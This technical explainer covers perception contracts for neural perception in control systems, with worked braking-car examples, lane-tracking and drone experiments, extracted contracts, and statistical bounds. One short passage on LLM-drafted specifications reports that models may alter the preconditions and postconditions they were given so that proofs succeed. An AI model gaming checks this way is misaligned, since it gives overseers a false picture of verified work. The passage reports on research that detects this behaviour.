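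Each condition is easy to meet on its own. Every network conforms to a contract that permits all estimates, and a contract that permits none is correct for every controller. A useful contract must meet both conditions, so it has to permit enough estimates for the network to conform to it, but few enough that it is still correct for the controller.

For the braking car at 20 metres per second, the invariant contains the states in which the true distance is at least 43.3 metres or the controller has already commanded braking in time. The car covers 2 metres between readings. At 45.3 metres or more, it can safely wait for another reading, so the contract can permit any estimate. Between 43.3 and 45.3 metres, the current reading is the last at which the car can still brake in time, so the contract permits only estimates of 50 metres or less, which trigger the brakes. Below 43.3 metres, a car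 within the invariant is already braking and its controller ignores new estimates, so the contract can again permit any estimate.

This contract is stricter than safety requires, as is a limit on every estimate. It relates each estimate only to the true distance, so it cannot account for whether an earlier estimate has already triggered the brakes.

Engineers can prove correctness because it involves only the controller and the car's movement, which they can write as formulas over a few numbers. A solver can then search all combinations of those numbers for a violation. Conformance also involves the camera, which nobody can model precisely. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) argue in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* that it makes no sense to try to prove anything about a real sensor, because engineers may not know all the environmental factors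 that affect its images. They therefore test conformance on samples, as do Astorga and colleagues.

Engineers can obtain a proof if they replace the camera with a mathematical model of its images. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) construct a mapping from states to images whose output they can bound, so that verification tools can cover every image the mapping allows. The result applies to a real camera only if its images match the model, which engineers can test but not prove.

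### The learning loop

Astorga and colleagues start with a controller that is safe when its estimates are perfect, and with an invariant that proves it. Their tool, Perceptor, then learns a contract in four steps.

1. Run the network on images for which the true state is known. Each image gives a pair consisting of the true state and the estimate. A solver labels the pair harmless if acting on the estimate preserves the invariant, and dangerous otherwise.
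2. Learn a decision tree that classifies every pair correctly. This tree is the proposed contract.
3. Use the solver to search for a counterexample, a pair that the tree permits but that breaks the invariant.
4. If the solver finds one, add it to the data as a dangerous pair and return to step 2. Otherwise, accept the contract.

An accepted contract is correct and includes every harmless pair from the images. Ordinary decision-tree programs can stop when most examples in each branch have the same label, but Perceptor has to continue until all of them do, because a single dangerous pair would invalidate the proof.

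Suppose the braking car's network produces these five pairs at 20 metres per second. The numbers are invented.

| True distance (m) | Estimate (m) | Overestimate (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 58.0 | 58.9 | 0.9 |
| 52.0 | 53.4 | 1.4 |
| 47.0 | 48.1 | 1.1 |
| 45.0 | 46.2 | 1.2 |
| 44.0 | 45.5 | 1.5 |

All five pairs are harmless, so the learner proposes a contract that permits every estimate. The solver returns a counterexample in which the true distance is 44 metres and the estimate is 60. The brakes would not trigger, and at the next reading the car would be 42 metres away, too close to stop. The learner now needs a threshold that separates this pair from the other five. The size of the overestimate separates them most widely, because the largest harmless overestimate is 1.5 metres and the dangerous one is 16. The learner sets the threshold midway between the two, so the new contract permits overestimates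 below 8.75 metres.

This contract also fails. It permits an estimate of 51 metres at a true distance of 44, which is 7 metres too high and does not trigger the brakes. Adding this pair lowers the threshold to 4.25 metres, and the solver finds no further counterexample. Whenever the true distance is below 45.3 metres, any permitted estimate is now below 49.55 metres and triggers the brakes.

The learned limit of 4.25 metres lies between the network's largest observed error and the derived limit of 4.7 metres. An overestimate of 4.5 metres would therefore violate the contract without endangering the car. The exact value of the learned limit depends on which counterexamples the solver returned.

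The contract the tree can learn also depends on which measurements it is given. Suppose the network had estimated 66 metres at a true distance of 58. This overestimate of 8 metres is harmless, but no single threshold on the difference can permit it and also exclude the overestimate of 7 metres at 44. The tree would need the true distance or the estimate as well as the difference between them.

The braking car's contract is simple enough to derive by hand. For systems with more complicated movement, Astorga and colleagues warn that the widest correct contract may not be expressible in a simple logic, and they doubt that people could write a suitable contract from a network's errors. One of their learned contracts applies when a car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre line and points slightly towards it. Let a be the error in the estimated position, in metres, and b the error in the estimated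 heading, in radians, where positive errors make the car steer away from the line. If a + b is less than 0.163, the contract requires b to be less than 0.132, or about 7.6 degrees. Otherwise, a + b must be less than 0.415, and the true position, true heading and estimated heading must satisfy another inequality. If both errors are negative, the contract doesn't limit them, because they only make the car steer harder towards the line. An engineer can follow this reasoning but would be unlikely to think of a rule that adds metres to radians.

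### Lane tracking in simulation

The contract comes from an experiment with a simulated electric car that has to stay in a lane 4 metres wide. The network, LaneNet, detects the lane markings, and other software uses them to estimate the car's distance from the centre line and its angle relative to that line. A standard steering controller acts on these estimates every 0.05 seconds.

Astorga and colleagues combined the two true values into one measure of how far the car is from the ideal position, V = √(d² + ψ²), where d is the distance in metres and ψ the angle in radians. Their strict invariant requires that V never increase. The controller achieves this with perfect estimates, but it is almost impossible with a real network when the car is near the centre line. If the car is slightly to the right of the line and the network estimates that it is slightly to the left, the controller steers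 right and V increases, although the car is in no danger.

The relaxed invariant allows V to increase as long as it stays at or below 1, which still keeps the car in its lane. The car starts within 1.2 metres and 15 degrees of the line, so V is at most 1.23 at the start and never exceeds that value. The car's reference point therefore stays within 1.23 metres of the line, and the edge of the lane is 2 metres from the line.

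The researchers generated 24,144 training images of roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into 40 regions and tried to learn a contract for each. A region counts as safe if every training estimate in it preserves the invariant. In an unsafe region, the contract must include only those that do. The learner used either the errors in position and heading or the true and estimated values of both.

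| Speed (m/s) | Invariant | Values used | Contracts in safe regions | Contracts in unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | Strict | Two errors | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 |
| 2.8 | Strict | All four | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 |
| 2.8 | Relaxed | Two errors | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| 2.8 | Relaxed | All four | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| 2.5 to 3.0 | Relaxed | Two errors | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| 2.5 to 3.0 | Relaxed | All four | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |

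Relaxing the invariant reduced the number of unsafe regions from 18 to 10. In safe regions at constant speed, it also cut the average time to learn a contract from between 10 and 17 minutes to less than 2. The resulting trees averaged fewer than five branches.

At constant speed with the relaxed invariant, the learner failed in seven regions with all four values and in only two with the errors, even though the four values contain all the information in the two errors. At least five of those seven regions therefore had a suitable contract that the learner did not find, so a failure by Perceptor does not show that no contract exists.

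To test the contracts on new images, the researchers simulated 800 drives of 20 seconds, each with at least 400 pairs. They measured the share of pairs that the contracts classified correctly. They call this precision, though statisticians would mostly call it accuracy. With the relaxed invariant, accuracy in safe regions was 99.9% whether the contracts used the two errors or all four values. In unsafe regions, it was 79.6% with the two errors and 88.6% with all four values. With the strict invariant, it was about 91% in most cases, but 53.6% in unsafe regions for contracts that used all four values.

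A correct contract never permits a dangerous estimate, so its only mistakes are to exclude harmless ones. The figure of 79.6% therefore means that the contracts unnecessarily rejected about a fifth of the pairs in unsafe regions. This kind of mistake is reassuring, but it would cause many false alarms.

A score of 99.9% shows that the contract separates harmless from dangerous estimates well, but it does not give the rate at which the network conforms to the contract. Suppose 40 of 100 estimates are dangerous, and a contract excludes all of them along with 10 harmless ones. The contract classifies 90% of the estimates correctly, but only 50% of the estimates conform to it.

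Testing estimates against a contract can reveal dangers that do not appear in the simulated drive. In one image, the car was in the rightmost of three lanes, but LaneNet detected only two. The software therefore placed the car in the left lane, and the controller did not steer right when it should have. This did not break the invariant at low speed, but it would have at higher speeds. A contract that covers both speeds excludes the estimate even if the test car is moving slowly.

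### The crop-row robot

The second experiment used a simulated farm robot that drives between two rows of crops 0.76 metres apart. A different network, ResNet-18, estimates the robot's position and heading relative to the rows. The robot must stay within 0.38 metres of the middle and keep its heading within 30 degrees of the rows' direction. Beyond that angle, the camera faces the crops and the network fails.

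From 7,733 images, Perceptor learned a contract for all 14 safe regions, whether it used only the two errors or all four values. For the 11 unsafe regions, it learned only 4 contracts with the two errors but all 11 with the four values. In the test drives, the contracts classified every pair from the safe regions correctly. In the unsafe regions, their accuracy was 83.3% with the two errors and 99.5% with all four values. The additional values clearly helped here, unlike in the constant-speed lane experiment.

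The researchers tested only the relaxed invariant on the robot, where it leaves a much smaller margin than it does for the car. Under their formula, the robot can be up to about 0.36 metres from the middle, which is only 2 centimetres inside the limit. Whether an invariant can safely be relaxed depends on the system and has to be calculated separately for each one.

### Simpler contracts with convex shapes

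Hsieh and colleagues had earlier used a simpler kind of set for the same two systems. For each region, they fit a linear formula that predicted the network's typical estimate from the true values. They then calculated the distance from this prediction to the nearest estimate that would break the invariant, and permitted every closer estimate. When the network estimates two values, the permitted set is a disc around the prediction. A disc is convex, meaning a straight line between any two points in it stays inside.

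For the braking car, such a set is an interval. Suppose the network's estimates are typically 1 metre too high and an overestimate of more than 4.7 metres is dangerous. The interval then has a radius of 3.7 metres and permits errors from −2.7 to 4.7 metres. Because it extends equally far on both sides of the typical error, it excludes an underestimate of 5 metres, even though that error is harmless.

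The radius also has to be small enough for the worst state in the region. Close to the lane's centre line, the strict invariant allows almost no error, so the radius shrinks towards zero and the contract excludes nearly all of the network's estimates. Smaller regions increased coverage, and with the finest division some contracts covered more than 90% of the estimates. Restricting the test images to two-lane roads also increased coverage, because the network's errors varied less. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as the probability that the system is safe, since the mix of test images may differ from the mix in real driving.

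Astorga and colleagues compared a later version of this method with their own on the lane-tracking car, using the relaxed invariant at constant speed. They trained on one simulated road and tested on three.

| Measure | Learned contracts, two errors | Learned contracts, four values | Convex sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with a result | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Average time per region (s) | 93.7 | 97.6 | 5.3 |
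| Harmless training pairs included, safe regions | 100% | 99.98% | 94.7% |
| Harmless training pairs included, unsafe regions | 100% | 100% | 50.9% |
| Test pairs classified correctly, safe regions | 99.9% | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Test pairs classified correctly, unsafe regions | 96.4% | 96.6% | 56.8% |

The convex method always returns a set because it can make the radius as small as necessary, but in the worst unsafe region that set contained none of the harmless training pairs. The averages for the learned contracts can only cover regions where learning succeeded, so the comparison somewhat favours them. In safe regions the convex sets performed nearly as well and took about a twentieth of the time, so an engineer might reasonably try them first and use Perceptor where they fail.

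### Where the proof stops

In the ten regions that remained unsafe under the relaxed invariant, some of LaneNet's estimates were dangerous, so the network cannot conform to any correct contract there. Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated car is not safe with this network. For example, when the car is near the edge of the lane and facing outwards, the network often fails and the controller steers the car off the road. A contract for such a region describes what a better network would have to do. The contracts for the safe regions do not prove the car safe either, because the invariant limits only the combined measure V and does not by itself prevent the car from moving into an unsafe region.

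The correctness proofs also have a gap. The solver, Gurobi, approximates the trigonometric functions in the car's movement, so it sometimes returns a false counterexample that the contract already excludes. The researchers used a second solver, Z3, to identify these, and accepted the contract if Gurobi returned only false counterexamples. They recognize that this is not a proof, because a real counterexample might still exist, and they suggest more powerful verification methods for future work. Hsieh and colleagues had used one such method, checking their convex sets against the controller's C code with the program verifier CBMC.

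All the labels came from a simulator, which provides the car's exact position. On a real road, engineers would have to measure it, and a half-metre measurement error could make a dangerous overestimate of 5 metres look like a harmless one of 4.5. The simulated lane images varied only in the number of lanes and the lighting. *FalconGym* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a photorealistic simulator for small drones and tests on a real drone, but its drone has no perception contract.

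### Narrowing the environment

Engineers can also exclude the conditions that cause dangerous estimates. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that does this automatically. It learns a contract for a wide range of conditions and calculates where the system could go if it acted on any estimate the contract permits. If the system might violate its requirement, the algorithm removes the conditions with the largest errors, divides the starting positions into smaller groups and tries again. This adjusts the contract's assumption and guarantee together.

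The researchers applied it to the simulated landing of an aircraft whose camera detects points on the runway. The conditions were the ambient brightness and the angle of the sun. After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a set of conditions in which the aircraft would land safely if its estimates conformed to the contract. The excluded conditions unexpectedly included normal brightness combined with a sun angle that caused glare on the runway. At the same sun angle in darker surroundings, the sunlight made up for the lack of other light and the system worked well. An engineer who wrote the assumption by hand might have set a minimum brightness and missed the glare.

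The aircraft met its requirement in all 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions, but failed in 8 of 10 under the excluded conditions. For another group of starting positions, the algorithm reported a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from those positions failed.

However, only 92.4% of the sampled estimates conformed to the landing contract. The safety proof requires all of them to conform, so it does not apply to the actual system. In a second experiment, in which a simulated drone flew through a series of gates, conformance was only 72.4%. The drone still completed all 20 test flights under the permitted conditions, which suggests but does not prove that many estimates outside the contract were harmless. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Turnquist, 2025) instead calculates error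 bounds that hold with a stated confidence and vary with the system's state.

### A test on a real quadcopter

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) developed a related method in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* that reverses the direction of the contract. An inverse perception contract gives, for each estimate, a set that should contain the true value. A controller can use this set in flight, when the true value is unavailable. They tested the method on a physical quadcopter that had to land on a pad at an unknown position. Miao and colleagues later used a similar reversal to correct a simulated car's estimates while it was driving.

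The researchers collected 5,000 pairs of estimated and true pad positions on real flights, using a motion-capture system to measure the true positions. They then trained a small neural network to output an ellipsoid around the pad's likely position. The training penalized ellipsoids that missed the pad or were too large, since an enormous ellipsoid would always contain the pad but be useless for landing.

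To land safely, the quadcopter had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. It did so only when the ellipsoid was small enough to fit in such a box. Otherwise it moved closer and measured again. If the ellipsoid contains the pad's true position, this rule guarantees a safe landing. The quadcopter landed safely in all 10 trials. When it always relied on its first estimate instead, it failed in 9 out of 10 trials.

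This experiment answers the objection about simulated labels, at least in a laboratory where a motion-capture system can measure positions accurately. It provides less evidence about neural perception, because the camera software recognized a printed marker similar to a QR code, and most of the error came from a delay between the camera and the motion-capture system. The sample was also small, with ten landings in one room.

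The researchers also increased the delay after training by raising the number of images waiting in the camera's buffer from one to five. The share of measurements in which the ellipsoid did not contain the true position rose from 0.19% to 11.05%, although the pad and the quadcopter had not changed. A contract learned from data can thus fail because of a software setting that its assumption omits.

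Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* that researchers had not studied perception contracts under visual conditions different from those in the original data. They propose a separate check before a system enters a new environment. From the original data, they calculate a range for how often the network produces each estimate in each true state, and the system's lowest possible chance of success if the rates stay within those ranges. They then use data from the new environment to calculate the probability that its rates fall within the same ranges.

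In a simulated navigation task, this probability was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four tests with no change in the environment, and zero in ten tests with a large shift in the estimates. Those large shifts reduced the success rate from 100% to about 50% or less. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not clearly classify them as inside or outside the original model. The check can therefore detect a severe change, but it is unknown whether it can detect a subtle one, such as slightly more glare on a familiar runway. Peper and colleagues plan to apply the method to physical drones and aircraft landing.

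## Extracting contracts from trained networks, reference code and documents

Learning a perception contract requires images paired with measurements of the true state. Engineers without such images can try to extract a contract from the network's weights, the older algorithms it replaces, a second network or written requirements. Each source can yield contracts precise enough to check automatically, but a contract can expose a fault in a component only if it contains information from outside that component.

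### Patterns of active neurons

Many networks consist of ReLU neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) used these states to extract contracts from trained networks.

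A network with two neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it replaces the braking car's controller and receives the estimated distance d in metres and the speed v in metres per second. Its neurons compute

n₁ = max(0, 50 − d)
n₂ = max(0, 20 − v)

and the network commands full braking if n₁ − 2n₂ is greater than zero. At 40 metres and 20 metres per second, n₁ is 10 and n₂ is 0, so the car brakes.

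In this case n₁ is active and n₂ is inactive. The same pattern occurs whenever the distance is below 50 metres and the speed is at least 20 metres per second, and the result is then 50 − d, which is positive. This proves a contract that assumes those two conditions and guarantees full braking. The contract needs both conditions. At 40 metres and 10 metres per second, the result is 10 − 20 = −10, and at 60 metres and 20 metres per second it is 0, so the car does not brake in either case.

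The network also satisfies an unsafe contract. When n₁ is inactive, the distance is at least 50 metres and the result is −2n₂, which is never positive. The network therefore never brakes at 50 metres or more, whatever the speed. This is a fault, because at 22 metres per second the car needs 51.3 metres to stop after the command. The proof is as valid as the first contract's, and the fault can be found only by checking the contract against the stopping distance, which is not in the network.

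The method works the same way in larger networks. Once the states of all the neurons up to some layer are fixed, each neuron's output is a linear formula in the inputs, and the inputs that produce those states form a convex region. Gopinath and colleagues start from one input that gives the desired output and record the state of every neuron. They then drop neurons from the pattern as long as a solver can prove that the remaining pattern still guarantees the output.

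Such a region often contains little more than near copies of the original input. To cover more inputs, the researchers also looked for patterns within a single hidden layer. They recorded the neurons' states for many inputs, trained a decision tree to predict the output from them, and gave the tree's rules to the solver.

They tested this on a network with six layers of 50 neurons from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. One pattern in the fifth layer predicted the advice "clear of conflict" and matched 109,417 of the 384,221 recorded inputs. The solver proved a stricter version of it within five minutes. It also proved 3,600 contracts for separate regions of inputs, at about a minute each. Specialists confirmed that some of the results were correct and new to them. One was that, at a particular distance and pair of angles, the speeds of the two aircraft made no difference to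 the advice.

Patterns can also speed up the proof of a human-written requirement. A direct proof of one ACAS Xu requirement took 31 minutes. Splitting the proof in two reduced the total to 7 minutes, with 5 spent proving that a pattern in the fifth layer produces the advice and 2 spent proving that the inputs covered by the requirement produce that pattern. This is probably the safest use of patterns, because the requirement comes from outside the network.

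Contracts extracted from image networks are harder to use. Gopinath and colleagues took a handwritten 1 that a network had misread as a 2, and extracted a region of images around it. From that region they could generate many more images that the network would misread in the same way. Such a region helps developers find the cause of an error, but a contract based on it would require the network to keep making that error. The contract's assumption would also be expressed in pixel values, which engineers cannot easily compare with an operational design domain (ODD) that specifies daylight and dry weather.

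### Preconditions inferred from a trained model

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) presents DeepInfer, a tool that extracts conditions on a model's input data to decide when to distrust its predictions. DeepInfer starts from a condition on the output and works backwards through the layers. For example, a model with one input x might output sigmoid(2x), where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the output must be at least 0.95, then 2x must be at least about 2.94, so x must be at least about 1.47. Real layers have many inputs and usually no exact inverse, so DeepInfer uses a least-squares approximation and therefore doesn't prove that a prediction is right or wrong.

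The result is a condition on each feature, or column, of the input data. DeepInfer counts how often the validation data violate each condition and uses the average count as a threshold. For new data, it labels a prediction incorrect if, roughly, more features are above the threshold than below it.

The researchers tested 29 models on four public data sets covering diabetes, house prices, bank customers and credit applications. For the more accurate models, they report an average recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.59 and 0.52 for an earlier tool, SelfChecker. Recall here is the share of a model's correct predictions that the tool accepts, so a tool that accepts everything would have a recall of 1.00.

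DeepInfer often came close to doing so. It accepted all 292 predictions of one house-price model, of which 147 were wrong. It also accepted all 200 predictions of a credit model with only two errors, which gave it an accuracy of 99% although it had detected neither. It detected the largest share of errors for one of the bank models, where it rejected 54% of the wrong predictions but also 49% of the correct ones. (The paper's two results tables give different totals for this model and several others.)

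The study also reports a correlation of 0.88 between the number of violated preconditions and the number of wrong predictions. However, these totals come from data sets of very different sizes, and larger data sets naturally have more of both. Among the 12 bank models, which all used the same 2,116 test cases, violations ranged from 7,370 to 27,241 while wrong predictions stayed between 1,024 and 1,064.

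DeepInfer calculates its conditions from the model's weights and sets its threshold without checking any prediction against the right answer. If a model is confidently wrong about some kind of input, those inputs can therefore still satisfy its preconditions. The results give little reason to use violated preconditions as a safety check.

### Agreement among older algorithms

In some computer systems, neural networks have replaced long-used, hand-written algorithms. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the older algorithms as a source of contracts. Its tool, SpecTRA, needs only records of what these reference algorithms did, not their code.

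SpecTRA divides the possible inputs into small cells and keeps those with enough observations from every reference algorithm. It discards a cell if the algorithms together chose every possible output there, because the contract could not rule out any output in that cell. It then groups neighbouring cells into larger boxes. In each box, the contract permits any output that at least one algorithm chose in the cells that formed the box.

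The main test case was Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of streamed video from six bitrates. Records from two older algorithms yielded 30 contracts. One permits only the two lowest bitrates when the player has 4 to 5 seconds of video buffered and the last three segments were slow to download. This makes sense because a larger segment might not arrive before the buffered video runs out.

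A solver then checked three versions of Pensieve against the 30 contracts, with a limit of ten minutes each. The last column shows how often each version's decisions on test data satisfied the contracts that applied to them.

| Version | Proved | Counterexample found | Timed out | Test decisions that satisfied the contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 20 | 5 | 99% |
| Medium | 2 | 22 | 6 | 97% |
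| Large | 1 | 28 | 1 | 98% |

The networks rarely violated the contracts on the test data, but the solver found violations of most contracts because it searches every input within set ranges, including combinations that seldom or never occur in use. Some violations are plainly bad decisions. For example, with only one segment buffered and a slow previous download, the large version chose the highest bitrate, whereas one of the older algorithms would have chosen the lowest.

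Other violations may be harmless or even improvements, since developers adopted the network to outperform the older algorithms. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore describe the contracts as guidance, not strict requirements. The grouping also introduces errors, because a box can include inputs for which SpecTRA has no observations. One of the two video algorithms violated the contracts in 13% of the test cases the contracts covered, even though its behaviour had helped to define them. For two network congestion-control algorithms, the figures were 19% and 21%.

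SpecTRA thus carries over the knowledge built into older software, along with any flaws that all the reference algorithms share. For the braking car, it could compare a learned controller with older controllers that use the same distance and speed. It would be much less useful for the image network, because no trusted algorithm estimates distances from the same images.

### A second network inside the formula

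In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) use a second network for concepts that nobody can define in terms of pixels. For example, to require a car to slow down at stop signs, they train a specification network to recognize the signs. A short formula then requires the driving network to command deceleration whenever the specification network detects a stop sign in an image. A solver can convert both networks into equations and search for an image that violates the formula.

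The specification network transfers what it learned from its training images, including its mistakes. If it misses a sign, the formula requires nothing of the driving network, and if it mistakes a red balloon for a sign, the formula requires the car to slow down. Suppose the driving network fails to respond to 100 signs. If the specification network recognizes 90 of them, the formula exposes 90 failures. But if both networks learned from the same summer photographs and all 100 signs are covered in snow, the formula may expose none. Xie and colleagues therefore advise developers to train the specification network on different data from the driving network, preferably with a different architecture. They suggest that regulators could also supply such networks.

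The researchers ran 2,200 verification tasks on small networks that classify handwritten digits or German traffic signs. One property required the tested network to agree with a specification network whenever the latter recognized a particular class. All the traffic-sign networks satisfied this property, but none of the digit networks provably did. The researchers believe the traffic-sign networks satisfied it because their images were only 16 by 16 pixels, so the result is weak evidence about networks that process images from a car's camera.

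A specification network can also restrict the search to realistic images. In another test, the researchers used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its training images and usually reproduces unfamiliar ones badly. When the formula covered only images that the autoencoder reproduced well, the counterexamples were more meaningful and resembled the training data. Without this condition, they were often random noise. The condition makes counterexamples more useful to developers, but it also excludes any real image that the autoencoder reproduces badly, such as a photo of an unusual sign.

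### Specifications drafted by language models

For ordinary code, a language model can draft preconditions and postconditions from the program itself or from a description of what it should do. A checker then tries to prove that the program meets them. In *Beyond Basic Specifications* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote specifications for 49 small C programs and could revise them after failed checks. With the best instructions, the checker accepted Gemini 2.5 Pro's specifications for 48 programs in at least one of five attempts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's for 26. *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) summarizes a separate study of C programs, in which no revisions were allowed and verification success rates for three models ranged from 83% to 95%. These figures count successful proofs and don't measure how often a specification matches what the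 programmer wanted.

A checker is good at catching invalid statements. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) examined 50 incorrect sets of postconditions from GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 and attributed 54% of the failures to misuse of the specification language or its functions. These mistakes caused compilation errors or runtime violations, so developers would notice them.

Checkers can also reject correct statements. *Enhancing LLM-based Specification Generation via Program Slicing and Logical Deletion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop whose counter never falls below zero if the function's input is non-negative. If the model has not yet written that precondition, the checker cannot prove the statement about the loop, and some tools then delete it. The paper's own tool first uses a language model to judge such statements and runs the checker only at the end. It verified 37 of 51 simple programs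 and 10 of 11 with more complex loops.

Specifications that are true but too weak are more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a Java method that should swap the case of a letter and leave other characters unchanged. The drafted postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter. The checker found no errors, but it would also have accepted a method that turned every lowercase letter into "A". In an example from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a program had to pair numbers with no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3 Codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6.

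A model can also make a proof easier by changing what it has to prove. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) therefore checks whether models altered the preconditions and postconditions they were given. *Beyond Basic Specifications* warns of a similar risk with axioms. The checker accepts them without proof, so a false one can invalidate the whole verification.

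Tests with known answers catch many of these faults. *VERINA* (2025) uses some tests to check that a postcondition accepts correct outputs and others to check that it rejects incorrect ones. For the letter-swapping method, a specification that accepts "A" as the result for "b" would fail the second kind. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) compared drafts for 110 programs with experts' solutions. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote several wrong postconditions that the code provably met, and the tests exposed them. Four programs had preconditions that were too weak or postconditions that were too strong. The model corrected all four after the researchers added tests that the verifier had to reject.

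*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) points out that specifications extracted from code may inherit the code's bugs. Suppose the braking car is required to brake at 50 metres or less, but a programmer sets the threshold to 40 by mistake. A model that reads the code may write that the controller brakes at 40 metres or less, and the checker will prove it. If the model reads the requirement instead, the proof fails and exposes the error.

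### Where the information comes from

The sources differ in how much they add to what is already in the component.

| Source of the contract | Information from outside the component | Errors it can bring in |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron patterns | Only the output property that somebody chose | The network's faults |
| Inferred preconditions | Only the required output level | The model's confident mistakes |
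| Reference algorithms | Decisions by older software | Shared bad habits, and gaps between observations |
| Specification network | What a second network learned | Missed or false detections, especially those that both networks share |
| Language model reading the code | The model's general knowledge | The code's bugs |
| Language model reading requirements | The written requirements | Misreadings, and mistakes in the requirements |

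A component is bound to satisfy a contract mined from its own traces, and contracts from the first two sources have the same weakness. They can help engineers understand a network or notice when it changes, but they cannot show that its behaviour is right.

The other sources are only partly independent. A specification network trained on the same images adds little, and two older algorithms may both follow the same textbook. A language model that writes both the code and its specification may make the same mistake about a requirement in both, such as confusing feet with metres, and the proof will then succeed despite the error. A person who knows the intended behaviour can catch this by writing a few tests with explicit units.

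The image network's 4.7-metre limit already comes from outside the network. A solver cannot prove that the network meets this limit, so engineers have to compare the network's estimates with measured distances to find out how often the guarantee holds.

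## Measuring how often a contract holds

A network trained on images will probably exceed any useful error limit at some point, so engineers attach a probability to its contract. A probabilistic contract adds a number p to the assumption and guarantee of an ordinary contract. A system meets it if a randomly chosen trace satisfies the ordinary contract with probability at least p. For the braking car, the contract might require that, on at least 99% of approaches at 20 metres per second in daylight and dry weather, the network never overestimates the distance by more than 4.7 metres.

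### Probability and confidence

Engineers can only estimate this probability from tests, and a lucky set of test drives can make a network look better than it is. They therefore need to state a confidence as well as a probability. In *ScenicProver*, a verification procedure receives a confidence level c and returns a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds. The procedure is sound if, over many repetitions, at least a share c of its bounds are correct. A result of "at least 99%, with 99.9% confidence" thus allows up to one approach in 100 to break the contract and up to one set of tests in 1,000 to produce a bound that is too high. More testing reduces the risk of a bound that is too high, but only a better network or a weaker contract reduces the risk of a violation.

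The probability applies to whole traces, here complete approaches to an obstacle. Readings a tenth of a second apart share the same light, road and obstacle, so 1,000 readings from 25 approaches are not 1,000 independent tests. The failure rate is also lower per reading than per approach. If each reading has a 0.1% chance of breaking the limit, up to 4% of 40-reading approaches can break it.

The probability that a contract holds can be misleadingly high if many traces fall outside its assumption, because the contract holds automatically on those. Suppose engineers record 1,000 approaches, 900 of them in rain, and the network exceeds the limit on 10 of the 100 dry ones. The contract holds on 99% of all approaches, but the engineers need the figure for the dry approaches, the only ones to which it applies, and that is 90%.

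### What clean test runs support

Suppose n independent approaches all satisfy the contract. If the true probability is p, the chance of this result is pⁿ. With p at 99%, 1,000 clean approaches in a row would happen only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the true value is very probably higher. For a confidence of 99.9%, engineers rule out every p for which pⁿ is below 0.001. The smallest value that remains is

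p = 0.001^(1/n)

| Clean runs | Lower bound at 95% confidence | Lower bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.70% | 99.31% |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 99.93% |

If a contract holds in all n test runs, the upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%. The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to any number of violations. In 1,000 runs, one violation raises the bound at 99.9% confidence from 0.7% to about 0.9%.

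The calculation requires runs sampled at random from the conditions in which the car will drive. A thousand approaches to the same cardboard obstacle on the same afternoon support a claim only about those conditions. Engineers also have to choose the number of runs in advance, as *ScenicProver* does. Someone who keeps testing until the bound looks good will tend to stop after a lucky streak, and the stated confidence will be too high.

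Mined contracts need to be tested on new traces. Mining selects formulas that fit the recorded drives, so the absence of violations on those drives is no evidence about the next drive. Both assumptions mined earlier from drives A to F held on all six, although at most one of them could correctly describe a network that fails in the dark.

### Adding up several contracts

Suppose the network, the controller and the brakes each meet their contract on at least 99% of approaches. The composed contract can fail only if at least one of the three fails, so by the union bound it fails on at most 1% + 1% + 1% = 3% of approaches and holds on at least 97%. This is true whether or not the failures are related. If they were independent, the lower bound would be 97.03%. If all three components always failed on the same approaches, it would be 99%.

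Combining the three bounds also lowers the confidence. If each bound has a confidence of 99.9%, *ScenicProver* multiplies the three figures and reports 99.7%, which assumes that engineers obtained the evidence for each bound independently. Without that assumption, the three 0.1% chances of error add up to at most 0.3%, which also leaves 99.7% to the nearest tenth. The assumption makes little difference even when each bound has a confidence of 95%, where multiplying gives 85.7% and adding the chances of error gives 85%.

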